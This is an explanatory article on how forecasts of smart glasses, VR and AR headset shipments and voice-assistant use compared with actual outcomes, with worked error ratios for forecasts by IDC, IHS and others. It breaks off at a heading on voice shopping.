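# How forecasts about consumer AI devices and ambient assistants turned out

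## The devices, the forecasts and how a forecast is scored

Consumer AI devices are products with a built-in AI assistant that people wear or keep at home, such as glasses or speakers. An ambient assistant is the software that listens or watches through these devices and helps without anyone opening a screen. Since the early 2010s, market researchers, manufacturers and technologists have published forecasts of how many of these devices people would buy, and by what year. Enough of the target years have now passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

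### Ambient computing and the products that carry it

The wider idea is called "ambient computing", which has no agreed definition. Matuschak (2023), in *Ambient computing*, treats it as an extension of "ubiquitous computing", the computer scientist Mark Weiser's vision of machines spread through a person's surroundings, and knows of no founding paper that distinguishes the two. Digital Trends' *What is ambient computing?* defines it by computers acting without direct human commands. Companies use the phrase more loosely. Tech Monitor quoted Rick Osterloh, Google's head of devices, on technology that "just fades into the background when you don't need it". In 2022, as ZDNET reported, Osterloh also included people talking, typing or tapping on whatever device was at hand, which would cover ordinary phones. A forecast that ambient computing will arrive by some year could therefore be right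 under one definition and wrong under another, so forecasts about particular products are easier to check.

A voice assistant, such as Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa, is software that answers spoken requests. A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones that waits for a wake word, sends what follows to the company's servers, and plays back an answer or carries out a command. Voice assistants also run on phones, cars and televisions, so counts of assistants are far higher than counts of smart speakers and include devices whose owners may never speak to the assistant.

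Smart glasses without a display look like ordinary glasses but have small speakers, microphones, often a camera, and an assistant that the wearer talks to. They rely on a phone for much of what they do. Meta and the eyewear group EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban, lead this category with the Ray-Ban Meta line. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that Meta accounted for 94 percent of shipments of glasses without a display in the first half of 2026, as reported in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026). Growth had begun to slow by October 2026, according to KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*.

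Display glasses show images in the wearer's view. Older sources call them augmented-reality (AR) glasses or headsets. Many current models, from makers such as RayNeo, XREAL and Viture, plug into another device and act as a private screen for films and games. *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, puts the average price of display glasses at $516 to $547 up to 2030, compared with about $376 in 2026 for glasses without a display.

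Virtual-reality (VR) headsets cover the eyes and replace the wearer's surroundings with a computed scene, and mixed-reality headsets add a camera view of the room. Meta's Quest is the main consumer line. IDC counted 548,000 headsets of both kinds shipped in the second quarter of 2026, down 23.3 percent from a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026).

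AI pins are small, screenless devices worn on clothing, which their makers offer as a substitute for some uses of a phone. The best known is the Humane AI Pin. Pendants hang from the neck, and several record conversations and turn them into notes or reminders. Both markets are tiny compared with those for the other devices, and the makers have published few sales figures.

### Who makes the forecasts

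Most of the numbers come from market research firms, chiefly IDC, Omdia and Counterpoint. They estimate shipments every quarter or half-year, project them forward, and sell the detailed results. Tang's *Global Smart Glasses Ecosystem and Market Trends H1 2026 Update*, a paid Counterpoint report, lists investors among its intended readers and offers them an account of how the firm revised its forecast as component costs rose. Press releases with large percentages in their headlines advertise these reports, so the firms gain when newspapers quote them. They also gain from being right, at least over the year or two in which a client might notice, but this incentive is probably weaker for forecasts of more distant years.

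Consultancies tend to give away their forecasts and sell the advice that goes with them, and a forecast of sweeping change makes that advice look urgent.

Manufacturers make forecasts to reassure investors and to persuade suppliers and shops to commit money. Their official forecasts are often too vague to score. In EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026), the company's leaders committed to "solid revenue growth" over five years but gave no figure. More specific numbers sometimes reach the press unofficially. Early in 2026, Bloomberg reported a plan to double production of Meta's glasses to 20 million units by the end of the year. The blog Pixel Envy noted in *The Exact Same Things Were Said About Smart Glasses Ten Years Ago* that the story ran in the week Meta laid off a tenth of the staff in Reality Labs, its hardware division. It suspected that this was no coincidence, though that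 is only a suspicion. Production plans also don't forecast what people will buy, though readers can easily mistake them for sales forecasts.

Technologists and futurists seek attention with their forecasts, and few face any consequences when they are wrong, because few readers go back to a ten-year-old column. By contrast, in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting panel that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to lead, volunteers gave probabilities for questions with a closing date, and the organisers scored them. But most of those questions looked only one to six months ahead, according to *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for a philanthropic funder. Muehlhauser also examined older exercises that looked ten years or more ahead, and found that many seem to have had no concrete plan for checking the results.

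### Shipments, installed base, use and money

"Ten million smart glasses by 2026" could describe any of four quantities.

Shipments are the units that makers send to shops or buyers in a period. Omdia estimated that makers shipped 8.7 million AI glasses in 2025, 7.4 million of them from Meta, according to BizTechReports' *Global AI glasses shipments reach 8.7 million units* (2026). EssilorLuxottica reported selling more than 7 million that year, without specifying whether to shops or to wearers. That figure agrees well with Omdia's estimate for Meta, but Omdia published two months later and may have relied on the company's announcement.

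The installed base is the number of devices in people's hands at a given moment. Nobody outside the companies can observe it directly, but cumulative sales set an upper limit. UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* (2026) adds the 7 million pairs sold in 2025 to the 2 million that EssilorLuxottica announced a year earlier, for a total of about 9 million since October 2023. The installed base must be smaller, because some pairs have broken or gone missing, others may still be in shops, and the sales periods in the two announcements overlap by a few weeks.

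Active use is how many people use a device or feature in a given period, and for what. Glasses left in a drawer count toward shipments but not active use. A speaker used only to set kitchen timers counts as in active use, but it is poor evidence for a forecast that people would shop by voice.

Revenue can move differently from all of these. IDC forecasts that annual shipments of display-less glasses will double, from 13.6 million in 2026 to 27.3 million in 2030, while the average price falls from $376 to $229. Those figures imply that revenue will rise only about a fifth, from $5.1 billion to about $6.3 billion. If they hold, someone who forecast a doubling would be right about units but wrong about revenue. Company accounts can also combine different products. EssilorLuxottica's wearables revenue grew 20 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20%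 Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026) explains that this category includes both AI glasses and Nuance Audio, the company's hearing glasses. Growth in AI glasses alone could be higher or lower.

### The error ratio

The error ratio is the forecast divided by the outcome:

error ratio = forecast ÷ outcome

A ratio of 5 means the forecast was five times the actual figure, a ratio of 0.5 means it was half, and a ratio of 1 means it was exact.

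Dividing the forecast by the outcome works better for young products than subtracting one from the other. A miss of 5 million units is negligible for smartphones, which sell by the billion, but it is larger than the whole market for display glasses, which IDC puts at 3 million units in 2026. Errors in growth forecasts also compound. If an analyst expects a market to grow 40 percent a year and it grows 30 percent, the forecast is 1.08 times too high after one year and 2.1 times too high after ten. A ratio of 2 is therefore a much milder fault on a ten-year forecast than on a one-year forecast, and a ratio means little without its horizon.

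Percentage error, the measure most businesses use, penalises high forecasts more than low ones because it divides the size of the miss by the outcome. If 10 million units ship, a forecast of 50 million is wrong by 400 percent and a forecast of 2 million by only 80 percent, although each is out by a factor of five. A forecast that is too low can never be wrong by more than 100 percent, whereas the error of one that is too high has no limit. Tofallis (2021), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, shows that choosing between methods by their average percentage error therefore favours those that predict too low. Tofallis proposes using the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome, which treats the two misses alike, since ln 5 is about 1.6 and ln 0.2 is about −1.6. Averaging the logarithms also avoids a false impression of bias. The ordinary mean of the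 ratios 5 and 0.2 is 2.6, which suggests a habit of forecasting too high, but their geometric mean (the antilogarithm of the average logarithm) is 1, which correctly shows no bias either way.

The ratio works only when its numerator and denominator are both quantities above zero. It cannot score a forecast such as "by 2020 most people will talk to their computers", which has to be judged on whether it came true and, if so, how many years late.

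### Fixing the definition, the date and the source

Resolution means deciding, by a rule and a data source fixed beforehand, whether a forecast came true. Muehlhauser's review has examples of the problems that arise when these aren't set in advance. One forecast from 1964 was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could have come true in quite different decades depending on how many people need access for it to count as wide. Even a precise forecast can be hard to resolve. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only from age 15.

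The same problem affects smart eyewear over a shorter period. Omdia counted 1.9 million headsets and display glasses shipped in the first half of 2026, down 38.7 percent, according to MacTech's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in the first half of 2026* (2026). Its separate count of "AI glasses" was 4.2 million, more than double the year before, according to Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1* (2026). Tang's *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports Counterpoint's growth figure for AI glasses, 263 percent. A Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *IDC：二季度全球智能眼镜市场出货量同比增长35.3%* (2026), gives IDC's combined total for headsets and all kinds of smart glasses as 7.1 million, up 70.5 percent.

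Definitions account for much of that spread, but the choice of source matters too. Subtracting display-less glasses from IDC's totals leaves headsets and display glasses, which is roughly Omdia's "XR headwear" category. On that basis, IDC has about 2.4 million units for 2026, a rise of nearly 40 percent, while Omdia has a fall of nearly 40 percent. The two firms differ less on 2026 than on 2025, for which IDC's figures imply about 1.7 million units and Omdia's percentages imply about 3.1 million. A forecast of growth in this category would therefore be right or wrong depending on which firm's figures were used to score it.

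Even within one firm, IDC, the term "extended reality" has two meanings. Ubrani and Llamas (2026), in the release *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category*, use it as the umbrella term for virtual, augmented and mixed reality. *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* uses it for one product type with 46 percent of the market.

Suppose an analyst wrote in 2018 that "smart glasses will reach 10 million units in 2026", and that makers shipped 7 million glasses without displays, 1 million with displays and 4 million headsets in 2026. Suppose also that consumers had bought 6 million of the 8 million glasses by the end of that year.

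| What counts as "smart glasses" reaching people | Outcome | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses and headsets, shipped | 12 million | 0.83 |
| Glasses with or without a display, shipped | 8 million | 1.25 |
| The same glasses, in wearers' hands | 6 million | 1.7 |
| Display glasses only, shipped | 1 million | 10 |

The analyst could call this a slight underestimate and a critic could call it a tenfold error, and both would have the arithmetic right. The fair way to score the forecast is by what its words meant when it was published. If the 2018 report described images floating over the street, the last row applies, and a boom in a product the analyst never described does not make the forecast correct. If the report leaves the meaning open, the fair score is a range.

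Each forecast also needs a date, because firms revise their forecasts and the versions can score differently. Omdia's *AI Glasses Market Poised to Hit 10 Million Units in 2026*, published in September 2025, forecast 10 million units for 2026. Six months later Omdia expected more than 15 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market* (2026). If 2026 closes at 10 million, the older forecast scores 1 and the newer one more than 1.5.

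Forecasts made late in a year tend to score well because most of the year's data is already available. On 11 December 2025, *Global XR Shipments Rebound Behind Glasses-First Momentum, IDC Reports* (Llamas and Ubrani, 2025) forecast that shipments would grow 41.6 percent that year. IDC later counted growth of 44.4 percent, which gives an error ratio of 0.98 if the 2024 base is unchanged. The score is sound because the forecast and the count share a definition and a source, but with less than three weeks of the year left, it measures little beyond IDC's ability to total the quarters it already had data for.

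### Which forecasts survive

The forecasts that people still quote are a biased sample of those made. Bold numbers make headlines, while cautious ones stay in reports that only clients read. Years later, writers look for the forecasts that aged worst. Pixel Envy's post does this openly, setting excited press quotations about Google Glass from 2012 to 2014 beside a 2026 GQ article. The comparison is a fair argument against GQ, but it doesn't show how many people in 2013 expected Glass to fail. Muehlhauser complains that both believers in long-range forecasting and doubters choose examples selectively, with believers listing hits that look prescient and doubters listing disasters.

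Careful record-keeping reduces the problem but does not remove it. Open Philanthropy, the funder Muehlhauser wrote for, scored its staff's predictions. It warned that the scored predictions were not necessarily representative of the rest, and that staff usually scored their own.

The surviving forecasts about consumer devices probably make errors look larger than they typically were. It is harder to tell whether they make forecasters look too optimistic or too pessimistic. High numbers get more publicity when forecasts are made, so the surviving forecasts for products that flopped tend to be wildly optimistic. For products that succeeded, the memorable quotations come from sceptics. A publisher that forecast the same quantity every year provides a better sample, because its dull forecasts survive along with its embarrassing ones.

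## Analysts' shipment forecasts for smart glasses and headsets

### Google Glass and the forecasts around it

Google Glass was a spectacle frame with a small display above one eye, a camera and an internet connection. Google demonstrated it to developers in 2012 with skydivers who wore it as they jumped from a plane. In April 2013 it began shipping the glasses, for $1,500, to developers who had signed up early, and largely left them to work out what the glasses were for.

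That month the research firm IHS, which had taken over IMS Research, published two forecasts for smart glasses, which it defined as wearable computers with a head-mounted display. According to Evertiq's *High expectations of Google Glass*, the optimistic forecast was for shipments of 50,000 units in 2012, 124,000 in 2013 and 6.6 million in 2016, with a five-year total of 9.4 million. IHS expected growth of 250 percent in 2014, to about 434,000 units, so the total implies about 2.2 million in 2015. Shipments would therefore have had to grow fivefold in 2015 and triple in 2016.

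IHS's optimistic forecast of 9.4 million smart glasses shipped by 2016 depended on developers writing applications that added live travel updates, reviews or nutritional information to whatever the wearer was looking at. Without those applications, IHS reasoned, Google Glass would be little more than a wearable sports camera competing with the GoPro, and makers would ship only about 1 million smart glasses through 2016. Theo Ahadome, a senior analyst at IHS, thought the optimistic case more likely because Google already supplied this kind of information in other ways. *9.4 million smart glasses could be shipped by 2016, says IHS report* (Khedekar, 2013) described both cases but gave only the larger number in its headline.

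The pessimistic case was close to right. IDC's *Worldwide Shipments of Augmented Reality and Virtual Reality Headsets Expected to Grow* (June 2017) reported 162,458 AR headsets shipped in 2016, so the optimistic forecast was 41 times too high. IDC's figure includes heavy headsets that companies bought for industrial work, and leaving those out would make the ratio larger. The pessimistic forecast was 1 million units over five years. If makers had shipped as many units every year since 2012 as they did in 2016, the total would be about 810,000, and the forecast would be 1.2 times too high. IHS's failure scenario also roughly described the product that later sold by the million, since most of today's smart glasses have a camera and no display.

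In January 2015 Google stopped selling Glass to individuals. In ABI Research's *Smart Glasses Set for Significant Enterprise, Not Consumer, Adoption in 2015*, issued the following week, ABI analyst Nick Spencer blamed the idea of a general-purpose device. Smart glasses had proved useful for particular jobs, such as remote assistance and reading number plates. Spencer cited poor projectors and short battery life as obstacles for consumers. A more basic obstacle was that many people don't need glasses and many who do had moved to contact lenses. ABI expected businesses and public bodies to buy more than 90 percent of that year's smart glasses.

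Juniper Research had turned sceptical a few months earlier. According to Rosenbaum (2014), in *Fewer than 10M Smart Glasses/Year to Ship by 2017, Juniper Says*, the firm reasoned that companies would buy glasses for staff to share, so shipments would not pass 10 million a year until 2018. Its scepticism about Glass had pushed back the boom it expected by about two years without making it any smaller. The forecast was correct in the strict sense that shipments did not pass 10 million before 2018, but most readers would have taken it to mean roughly 10 million in 2018. The shares in IDC's *Demand for augmented reality/virtual reality headsets expected to rebound in 2018* (2018) imply about 420,000 AR headsets for that year, leaving out simple holders for a phone. That figure was also a forecast, but it suggests that Juniper was more than 20 times too high.

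In March 2018, ABI forecast that smart glasses shipments would rise from 225,000 in 2017 to 32.7 million in 2022, or 171 percent a year, according to Statista's *Smart glasses unit shipments worldwide in 2017 and 2022* (2018). With three months of 2022 left, IDC (2022) expected shipments of nearly 260,000 AR headsets for the year, down 8.7 percent, and growth rates it published later imply about 280,000. ABI's forecast was 117 to 126 times as high as these figures. It was also 3.7 times as high as the total for all AR and VR headsets in 2022, including gaming headsets, which was about 8.8 million.

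IDC made similar forecasts. In *AR headset prevalence is still a few years out* (2018), it pushed its projected growth in AR headsets further into the future because AR on phones was advancing faster. It still forecast 21.6 million AR headsets for 2022, about 80 times the actual number.

By 2022 IDC had become far more cautious about this category. Its forecast of 4.1 million AR headsets for 2026 may turn out to be reasonable. IDC now projects about 3 million display glasses for that year, which would give an error ratio of 1.4. But TechNode reports only 505,000 display glasses for the second quarter, and at that pace the year's total would be nearer 2 million. Omdia's count is lower still, at about 490,000 for the whole first half, based on the shares MacTech reports. If the second half is similar, the forecast will be about four times too high. IDC also expected businesses to drive the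 growth, but most display glasses now serve as private screens for films and games.

### IDC's forecasts for 2021

IDC has forecast shipments of AR and VR headsets several times a year for a decade. In 2017 it issued four forecasts for 2021. The first, published in March in *Worldwide augmented and virtual reality headset market expected to grow* (2017), was 99.4 million headsets. IDC lowered it in its June table, again in *Virtual reality headsets expected to drive near-term growth* (2017), and once more in *Virtual Reality moves from the pocket to the PC and console* (2017). Makers shipped 11.2 million headsets in 2021, according to IDC's *AR/VR Headset Shipments Grew Dramatically in 2021*.

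| IDC's release | Starting figure | Average growth per year | Forecast for 2021 | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | 10.1 million in 2016 | 58.0% | 99.4 million | 8.9 |
| June 2017 | 9.4 million in 2016 | 57.7% | 91.7 million | 8.2 |
| September 2017 | 13.7 million in 2017 | 56.1% | 81.2 million | 7.3 |
| December 2017 | 9.6 million in 2017 | 57.6% | 59.2 million | 5.3 |

IDC cut its forecast by 40 percent in nine months, almost entirely by lowering the starting figure. It kept the growth rate between 56 and 58 percent a year, so in all four releases it forecast that the market would grow about sixfold between 2017 and 2021. The market actually grew by about a third.

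IDC's starting figure for 2017 was also too high. At the end of September it expected makers to ship 13.7 million headsets that year, and in December it lowered this to 9.6 million. The growth rate it published the following March implies that they shipped about 8.4 million, so the September forecast was 1.6 times the actual figure. Tom Mainelli, an IDC vice president, acknowledged in September that VR had suffered from "unrealistic growth expectations", but said the market was still growing at a reasonable rate, when it was shrinking. If IDC had known the true figure for 2017 and still multiplied it by six, it would have forecast about 50 million for 2021, 4.5 times the actual number.

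In December 2017, most VR headsets were screenless viewers, cheap shells that hold a phone in front of the eyes. IDC correctly predicted that standalone headsets, which need no phone or computer, would replace them. In 2021, Meta's Quest 2, a standalone headset, made up 78 percent of all headset shipments, or about 8.7 million units. The market shares IDC forecast for 2021 imply 15.6 million standalone VR headsets, at most 1.8 times the actual number.

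The forecast was most wrong about AR. The December shares imply 19 million AR headsets for 2021, about 67 times the roughly 285,000 that shipped. The June forecast had been 24.6 million, with companies buying more than 80 percent of them. In March, IDC had forecast that 2021's AR headsets would be worth $48.7 billion, more than two and a half times its forecast for VR.

Changes in the category explain little of the miss. IDC's 2017 figures included screenless viewers, which had mostly gone from the market by 2021, but the December forecast is still 50 million without them. 2021 was also a favorable year for testing a forecast, because shipments hit a record. IDC's growth rate implies that makers shipped only 5.8 million headsets the year before. Repeating the 2016 figure in March 2017 as the forecast for 2021 would have scored 0.9.

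### The same test for 2026

When IDC reported record shipments for 2021, it also forecast that they would pass 50 million in 2026. IDC (2022) lowered this to 35.1 million in December, after prices rose and the economy weakened. A year later, the growth rates in IDC's *AR/VR Headset Market Forecast to Decline 8.3% in 2023* (2023) implied about 20.9 million for 2026. IDC's *AR/VR Market Rebounds with 18.1% Growth in Latest Quarter* (2025) still forecast 87 percent growth in 2026, which would take shipments past the 2021 record of 11.2 million.

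By the middle of 2026, makers had shipped far fewer devices than forecast. About 2.4 million of the devices in IDC's first-half total were headsets or display glasses. IDC's projections for the whole of 2026 are a fairer provisional outcome than double the first-half figure, because the holiday quarter is usually the largest and accounted for almost half of shipments in 2021. The projections total 6.2 million headsets and display glasses, or 19.8 million including glasses without displays.

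| Date of IDC's forecast | Forecast for 2026 | Error ratio, headsets and display glasses | Error ratio with display-less glasses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | over 50 million | over 8 | over 2.5 |
| December 2022 | 35.1 million | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| December 2023 | about 20.9 million | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| June 2025 | over 11.2 million | over 1.8 | over 0.6 |

The narrower count is the right one for scoring these forecasts because IDC made them for AR and VR headsets, a category that did not include display-less glasses. Llamas and Ubrani (2025), in *Global XR Shipments Rebound Behind Glasses-First Momentum*, got their combined total by adding figures from IDC's separate tracker for wearable devices. The December 2023 forecast looks almost perfect on the wider count only because display-less glasses, which it did not cover, made up for the shortfall in headset shipments.

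The change of category also changed how the market appeared in the news. In June 2025 IDC forecast that headset shipments would fall 12 percent that year. Three months later, IDC's *From Gaming to Gaining* (2025) forecast growth of 39.2 percent for headsets and display-less glasses together, and its first sentence made clear that the figure combined the two. IDC expected shipments of display-less glasses to more than triple. Based on its later figure of 2.7 million display-less glasses shipped in 2024, the forecast implies a fall of about a third in everything else.

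### How analysts build such forecasts

IDC attributes its figures to "proprietary tools and research processes" and does not explain its method in its press releases. Forecasting firms generally start by asking manufacturers, component suppliers and distributors what they have shipped and ordered. They combine the answers into a total, split it by product type and kind of buyer, and assign each part a growth rate based on expected launches, prices and software.

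In March 2020, IDC's *AR and VR Headsets Will See Shipments Decline in the Near Term* wrongly forecast that 76.7 million headsets would ship in 2024, in a table that broke the figure down by product.

| Product | Forecast for 2020 | Forecast for 2024 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone AR headsets | 0.41 million | 24.0 million | 176% |
| AR headsets tethered to another device | 0.25 million | 17.1 million | 188% |
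| Standalone VR headsets | 3.1 million | 25.3 million | 69% |
| VR headsets tethered to another device | 2.9 million | 10.3 million | 37% |

AR headsets made up 9 percent of the 2020 figure and 54 percent of the 2024 figure, so most of the 2024 total came from the products with the shortest sales record. That total was very sensitive to the growth rate assumed for them. Even if IDC had made the very optimistic assumption that AR shipments would double every year, it would have forecast about 11 million for 2024 rather than 41 million. In March 2024, IDC (2024) expected fewer than 1 million. IDC's later totals imply that makers shipped about 7.5 million headsets of all kinds that year, so the 2020 forecast was about ten times too high, slightly worse than the firm's first forecast for 2021.

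A high growth rate in a very small market is also easy to believe, because young products often do grow that fast for a year or two. When a market is only a few hundred thousand units, one new model or a handful of large orders can double it. In the 2020 release, IDC expected standalone AR shipments to grow 245 percent that year because of launches such as Microsoft's HoloLens 2. To keep growing at that rate, a maker has to find several times as many new buyers every year, and it is hard to estimate how many there are from the first buyers, who are often companies with a particular task in mind.

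Launches probably add to the optimism. Analysts hear about some new products well in advance, which gives them a definite reason to raise next year's number, but they get no similar notice that buyers will lose interest in existing models. In March 2017 IDC cited new devices, more content and lower prices as reasons for optimism. A year later it counted on the Oculus Go, HTC's Vive Pro and Lenovo's Mirage Solo, and in 2022 on a new Sony headset and Apple's entry into the market. IDC was not optimistic about every launch, and expected Apple's expensive Vision Pro to ship fewer than 200,000 units in 2024.

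The published forecasts were more precise than the evidence behind them justified. In its June 2017 table, IDC forecast 24,568,736 AR headsets for 2021, after sales of 162,458 units in the latest full year.

### Why recovery keeps arriving next year

The same pattern appears in forecasts for the year in progress or the year after. IDC repeatedly described a weak year as a pause and forecast strong growth to follow. Most of the outcomes below are estimates calculated from growth rates in IDC's later releases, so they are approximate.

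| Forecast made | Year forecast | Forecast (millions) | Outcome (millions) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 2019 | 8.6 (VR only) | 5.7 | at least 1.5 |
| March 2020 | 2020 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| March 2022 | 2022 | 16.5 | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| December 2022 | 2023 | 12.8 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| December 2023 | 2024 | 11.9 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| September 2024 | 2025 | 9.5 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| June 2025 | 2026 | over 11.2 | 6.2 (projected) | over 1.8 |

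The last three rows show that IDC repeatedly pushed back the date of an expected recovery. In December 2023, IDC forecast a "tremendous recovery" for 2024. In September 2024, its *Mixed and Extended Reality Headsets to Drive Strong Growth Through 2028* forecast a slight fall that year and growth of 41.4 percent in 2025. In June 2025, IDC expected a fall that year and growth of 87 percent in 2026. It now forecasts growth of 9.5 percent in 2026 and 78.6 percent in 2027.

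Each disappointment had a plausible cause that looked temporary. Phone makers stopped bundling screenless viewers in 2017. Headset prices rose in 2022 as the economy weakened, and household budgets were tight in 2023. Sony had too much stock in early 2024. In 2025 makers delayed launches and the United States imposed tariffs, and in 2026 memory chips became expensive. An analyst who sees each of these as a passing shock will expect normal growth to resume afterward, perhaps with some catching up.

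Nobody had established what normal growth was. In March 2022 IDC forecast average growth of 35.1 percent a year to 2026. IDC's *Slower Growth for AR/VR Headset Shipments in 2023* (2023) forecast 32.6 percent a year to 2027. Later releases gave 37.2, 36.3 and 38.6 percent for the years that followed, and the latest gives 38.4 percent from 2026 to 2030. Meanwhile, annual shipments roughly halved, from 11.2 million to fewer than 6 million. After every bad year IDC lowered its starting figure but kept the growth rate much the same, as it had in 2017.

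This also helps explain why the long-range forecasts missed by so much. The geometric mean of the seven ratios is about 1.6. An error of that size every year compounds to a factor of about ten over five years, which is close to the misses for 2021 and 2024, so the long-range misses need no separate explanation.

Headset shipments grew 92.1 percent in 2021, when the Quest 2 was cheap enough to attract people beyond committed gamers. The average growth rate in IDC's March 2020 release implies about 12.8 million headsets for 2021, only 1.1 times the actual number. The 2021 boom may have made the next forecast of recovery easier to believe. IDC's figures also show a recovery of about 12 percent in 2024, though Omdia had counted four consecutive years of decline by 2025.

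### The case for the forecasters

Defenders of such forecasts usually say that they record what analysts assumed at the time. Clients receive a series of revisions, and a client still relying on IDC's March 2017 figure that December had ignored three updates. Some forecasters also state their conditions. IHS made its optimistic case depend on good applications, but too few appeared. In its March 2020 forecast for that year, IDC assumed that factories would be back to normal by midyear.

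The defence is partly reasonable for a company deciding how many parts to order for next Christmas, because it can wait for the latest update. It is weaker for a company deciding whether to spend five years developing AR glasses, which will have spent the money by the time the revisions arrive. The defence also doesn't explain why the errors were all in the same direction. If analysts had only lacked information, some forecasts would have been too high and others too low, but all four of IDC's 2017 forecasts for 2021 and all seven of its shorter-term forecasts in the table above were too high.

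A conditional forecast is useful only if the forecaster also says how likely the conditions are. IHS's two cases differed by a factor of nine, so almost any outcome short of complete failure or runaway success would have fit between them. Only Ahadome's remark that the optimistic case seemed more likely can be scored, and it was wrong.

IDC's forecast of 78.6 percent growth in 2027 would mean shipments of about 11 million headsets and display glasses. Past forecasts have usually been about 1.6 times actual shipments, and dividing by that figure gives about 7 million. This correction assumes that the market still behaves as it did when headsets dominated it, which is less certain now that IDC expects display glasses to make up about half of shipments and to more than double in 2026.

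## Voice assistants in surveys and in usage records

Headset forecasts failed because too few people bought headsets. Voice assistants reached tens of millions of people, but the most widely quoted forecasts were about how people would use them, which shipment counts cannot measure. The evidence on use comes from surveys, in which people report their own behavior, and from usage records, which companies rarely publish. Figures for voice shopping from these two sources differ by a factor of about ten.

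### Half of all searches by 2020

In September 2014 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that in five years "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images", as VentureBeat (2014) reported. One in ten Baidu queries already came by speech. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, made the same forecast at the company's annual conference that year, according to China Internet Watch (2014).

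Ng considered speech and pictures a more natural way to communicate than text, but thought poor accuracy was holding speech back. According to CIO's *Future of mobile, IoT driven by speech recognition*, Ng estimated that speech recognition got about one word in 20 wrong, often enough to put people off. In May 2017, halfway through the forecast period, Google's error rate for English was 4.9 percent, a figure cited by the consultancy Deloitte. If the two figures are comparable, accuracy was still at about the level Ng had found annoying.

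Ng told the magazine Fast Company that speech and images would together reach 50 percent if progress continued at its current rate. Images then made up a much smaller share than speech, so the combined share had to grow roughly fivefold in five years, or 38 percent a year.

By 2020 marketers were repeating a different forecast, that voice would account for half of all searches by that year, and crediting it to comScore, a firm that measures online audiences. SISTRIX, a company that sells search-optimization software, followed the citations through a series of articles to a comScore presentation that does not contain the figure. SISTRIX traced the forecast instead to Ng's Fast Company interview, which the internet analyst Mary Meeker had quoted in a widely read annual report. In January 2020 Brodie Clark, a search-optimization specialist, emailed comScore, which replied that it had not published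 the prediction and named Ng as the source. When Clark asked what it had done to correct the error, comScore said it explained the matter whenever anyone asked.

As people repeated the forecast, they dropped image searches from it, moved its date from 2019 to 2020, and applied it to everyone instead of just Baidu's users. The last change matters most. Clark quotes a colleague who observed that Chinese speakers find talking faster and easier than typing characters, so a forecast for Baidu was never a good guide to searches in English.

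Ng's original forecast remains unresolved. Only Baidu could settle it, by publishing the share of its queries that came by speech or image in September 2019. MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2016* (2016) described growing use of voice on Baidu, which fits the forecast's direction but doesn't show that the share reached half. SISTRIX declared Ng wrong, adding that Baidu no longer led the Chinese market for voice search, but the spoken share of Baidu's own queries could have risen even as it lost that lead.

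In 2016 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 20 percent of US searches in Google's app and on Android phones were by voice. SISTRIX points out that this count included commands such as calling a friend or setting an alarm, which people wouldn't type into a search box. Google didn't update the figure over the next three and a half years, and SISTRIX takes this as a sign of slow growth, though that is a guess.

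SISTRIX's own surveys are better evidence. It collected 26,720 answers in Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2017 and another 7,620 in November 2019, and found no significant growth in the use of voice search. By then 65 percent of Americans used at least one voice assistant. For voice to reach half of all US searches, those people would have had to speak about three-quarters of their searches, assuming they searched as much as everyone else. SISTRIX counted users rather than searches, so the true share is unknown, but half is very unlikely.

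### Browsing without a screen

In October 2016 the research firm Gartner forecast that "30 percent of web browsing sessions will be done without a screen" by 2020. Gartner (2016) reasoned that devices such as Amazon's Echo would let people use the web while driving, cooking or exercising. MediaPost's *Gartner Predicts 30% Of Searches Without A Screen In 4 Years* (2016) almost immediately changed "browsing sessions" to "searches". SISTRIX traced Gartner's evidence to a 2014 Google article about the habits of people who already used voice search. The article did not include a figure for how many people used it.

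Gartner's forecast of browsing without a screen included checkpoints for the end of 2017, according to ISE Magazine's *Surviving Digital Disruption Storm Winds*. Few of the forecasts that marketers quote include any. But Gartner's release does not define a browsing session without a screen, and it is unclear whether asking a speaker for tomorrow's weather would count. SISTRIX notes that Google leaves questions with spoken answers out of the search reports it gives website owners, so those owners could not have counted such sessions.

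Ownership and usage figures still give a rough upper limit on the share of browsing sessions done by voice. In 2018 the software company Episerver found that 39 percent of consumers owned a voice-assisted device and that 60 percent of those owners never browsed the internet with it, according to Retail Dive. That leaves about 16 percent of consumers who ever did. If they browsed as much as other people, they could not have produced 30 percent of sessions even if they had stopped using screens. Use would have had to change greatly in the remaining two years.

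### The $40 billion forecast for voice shopping

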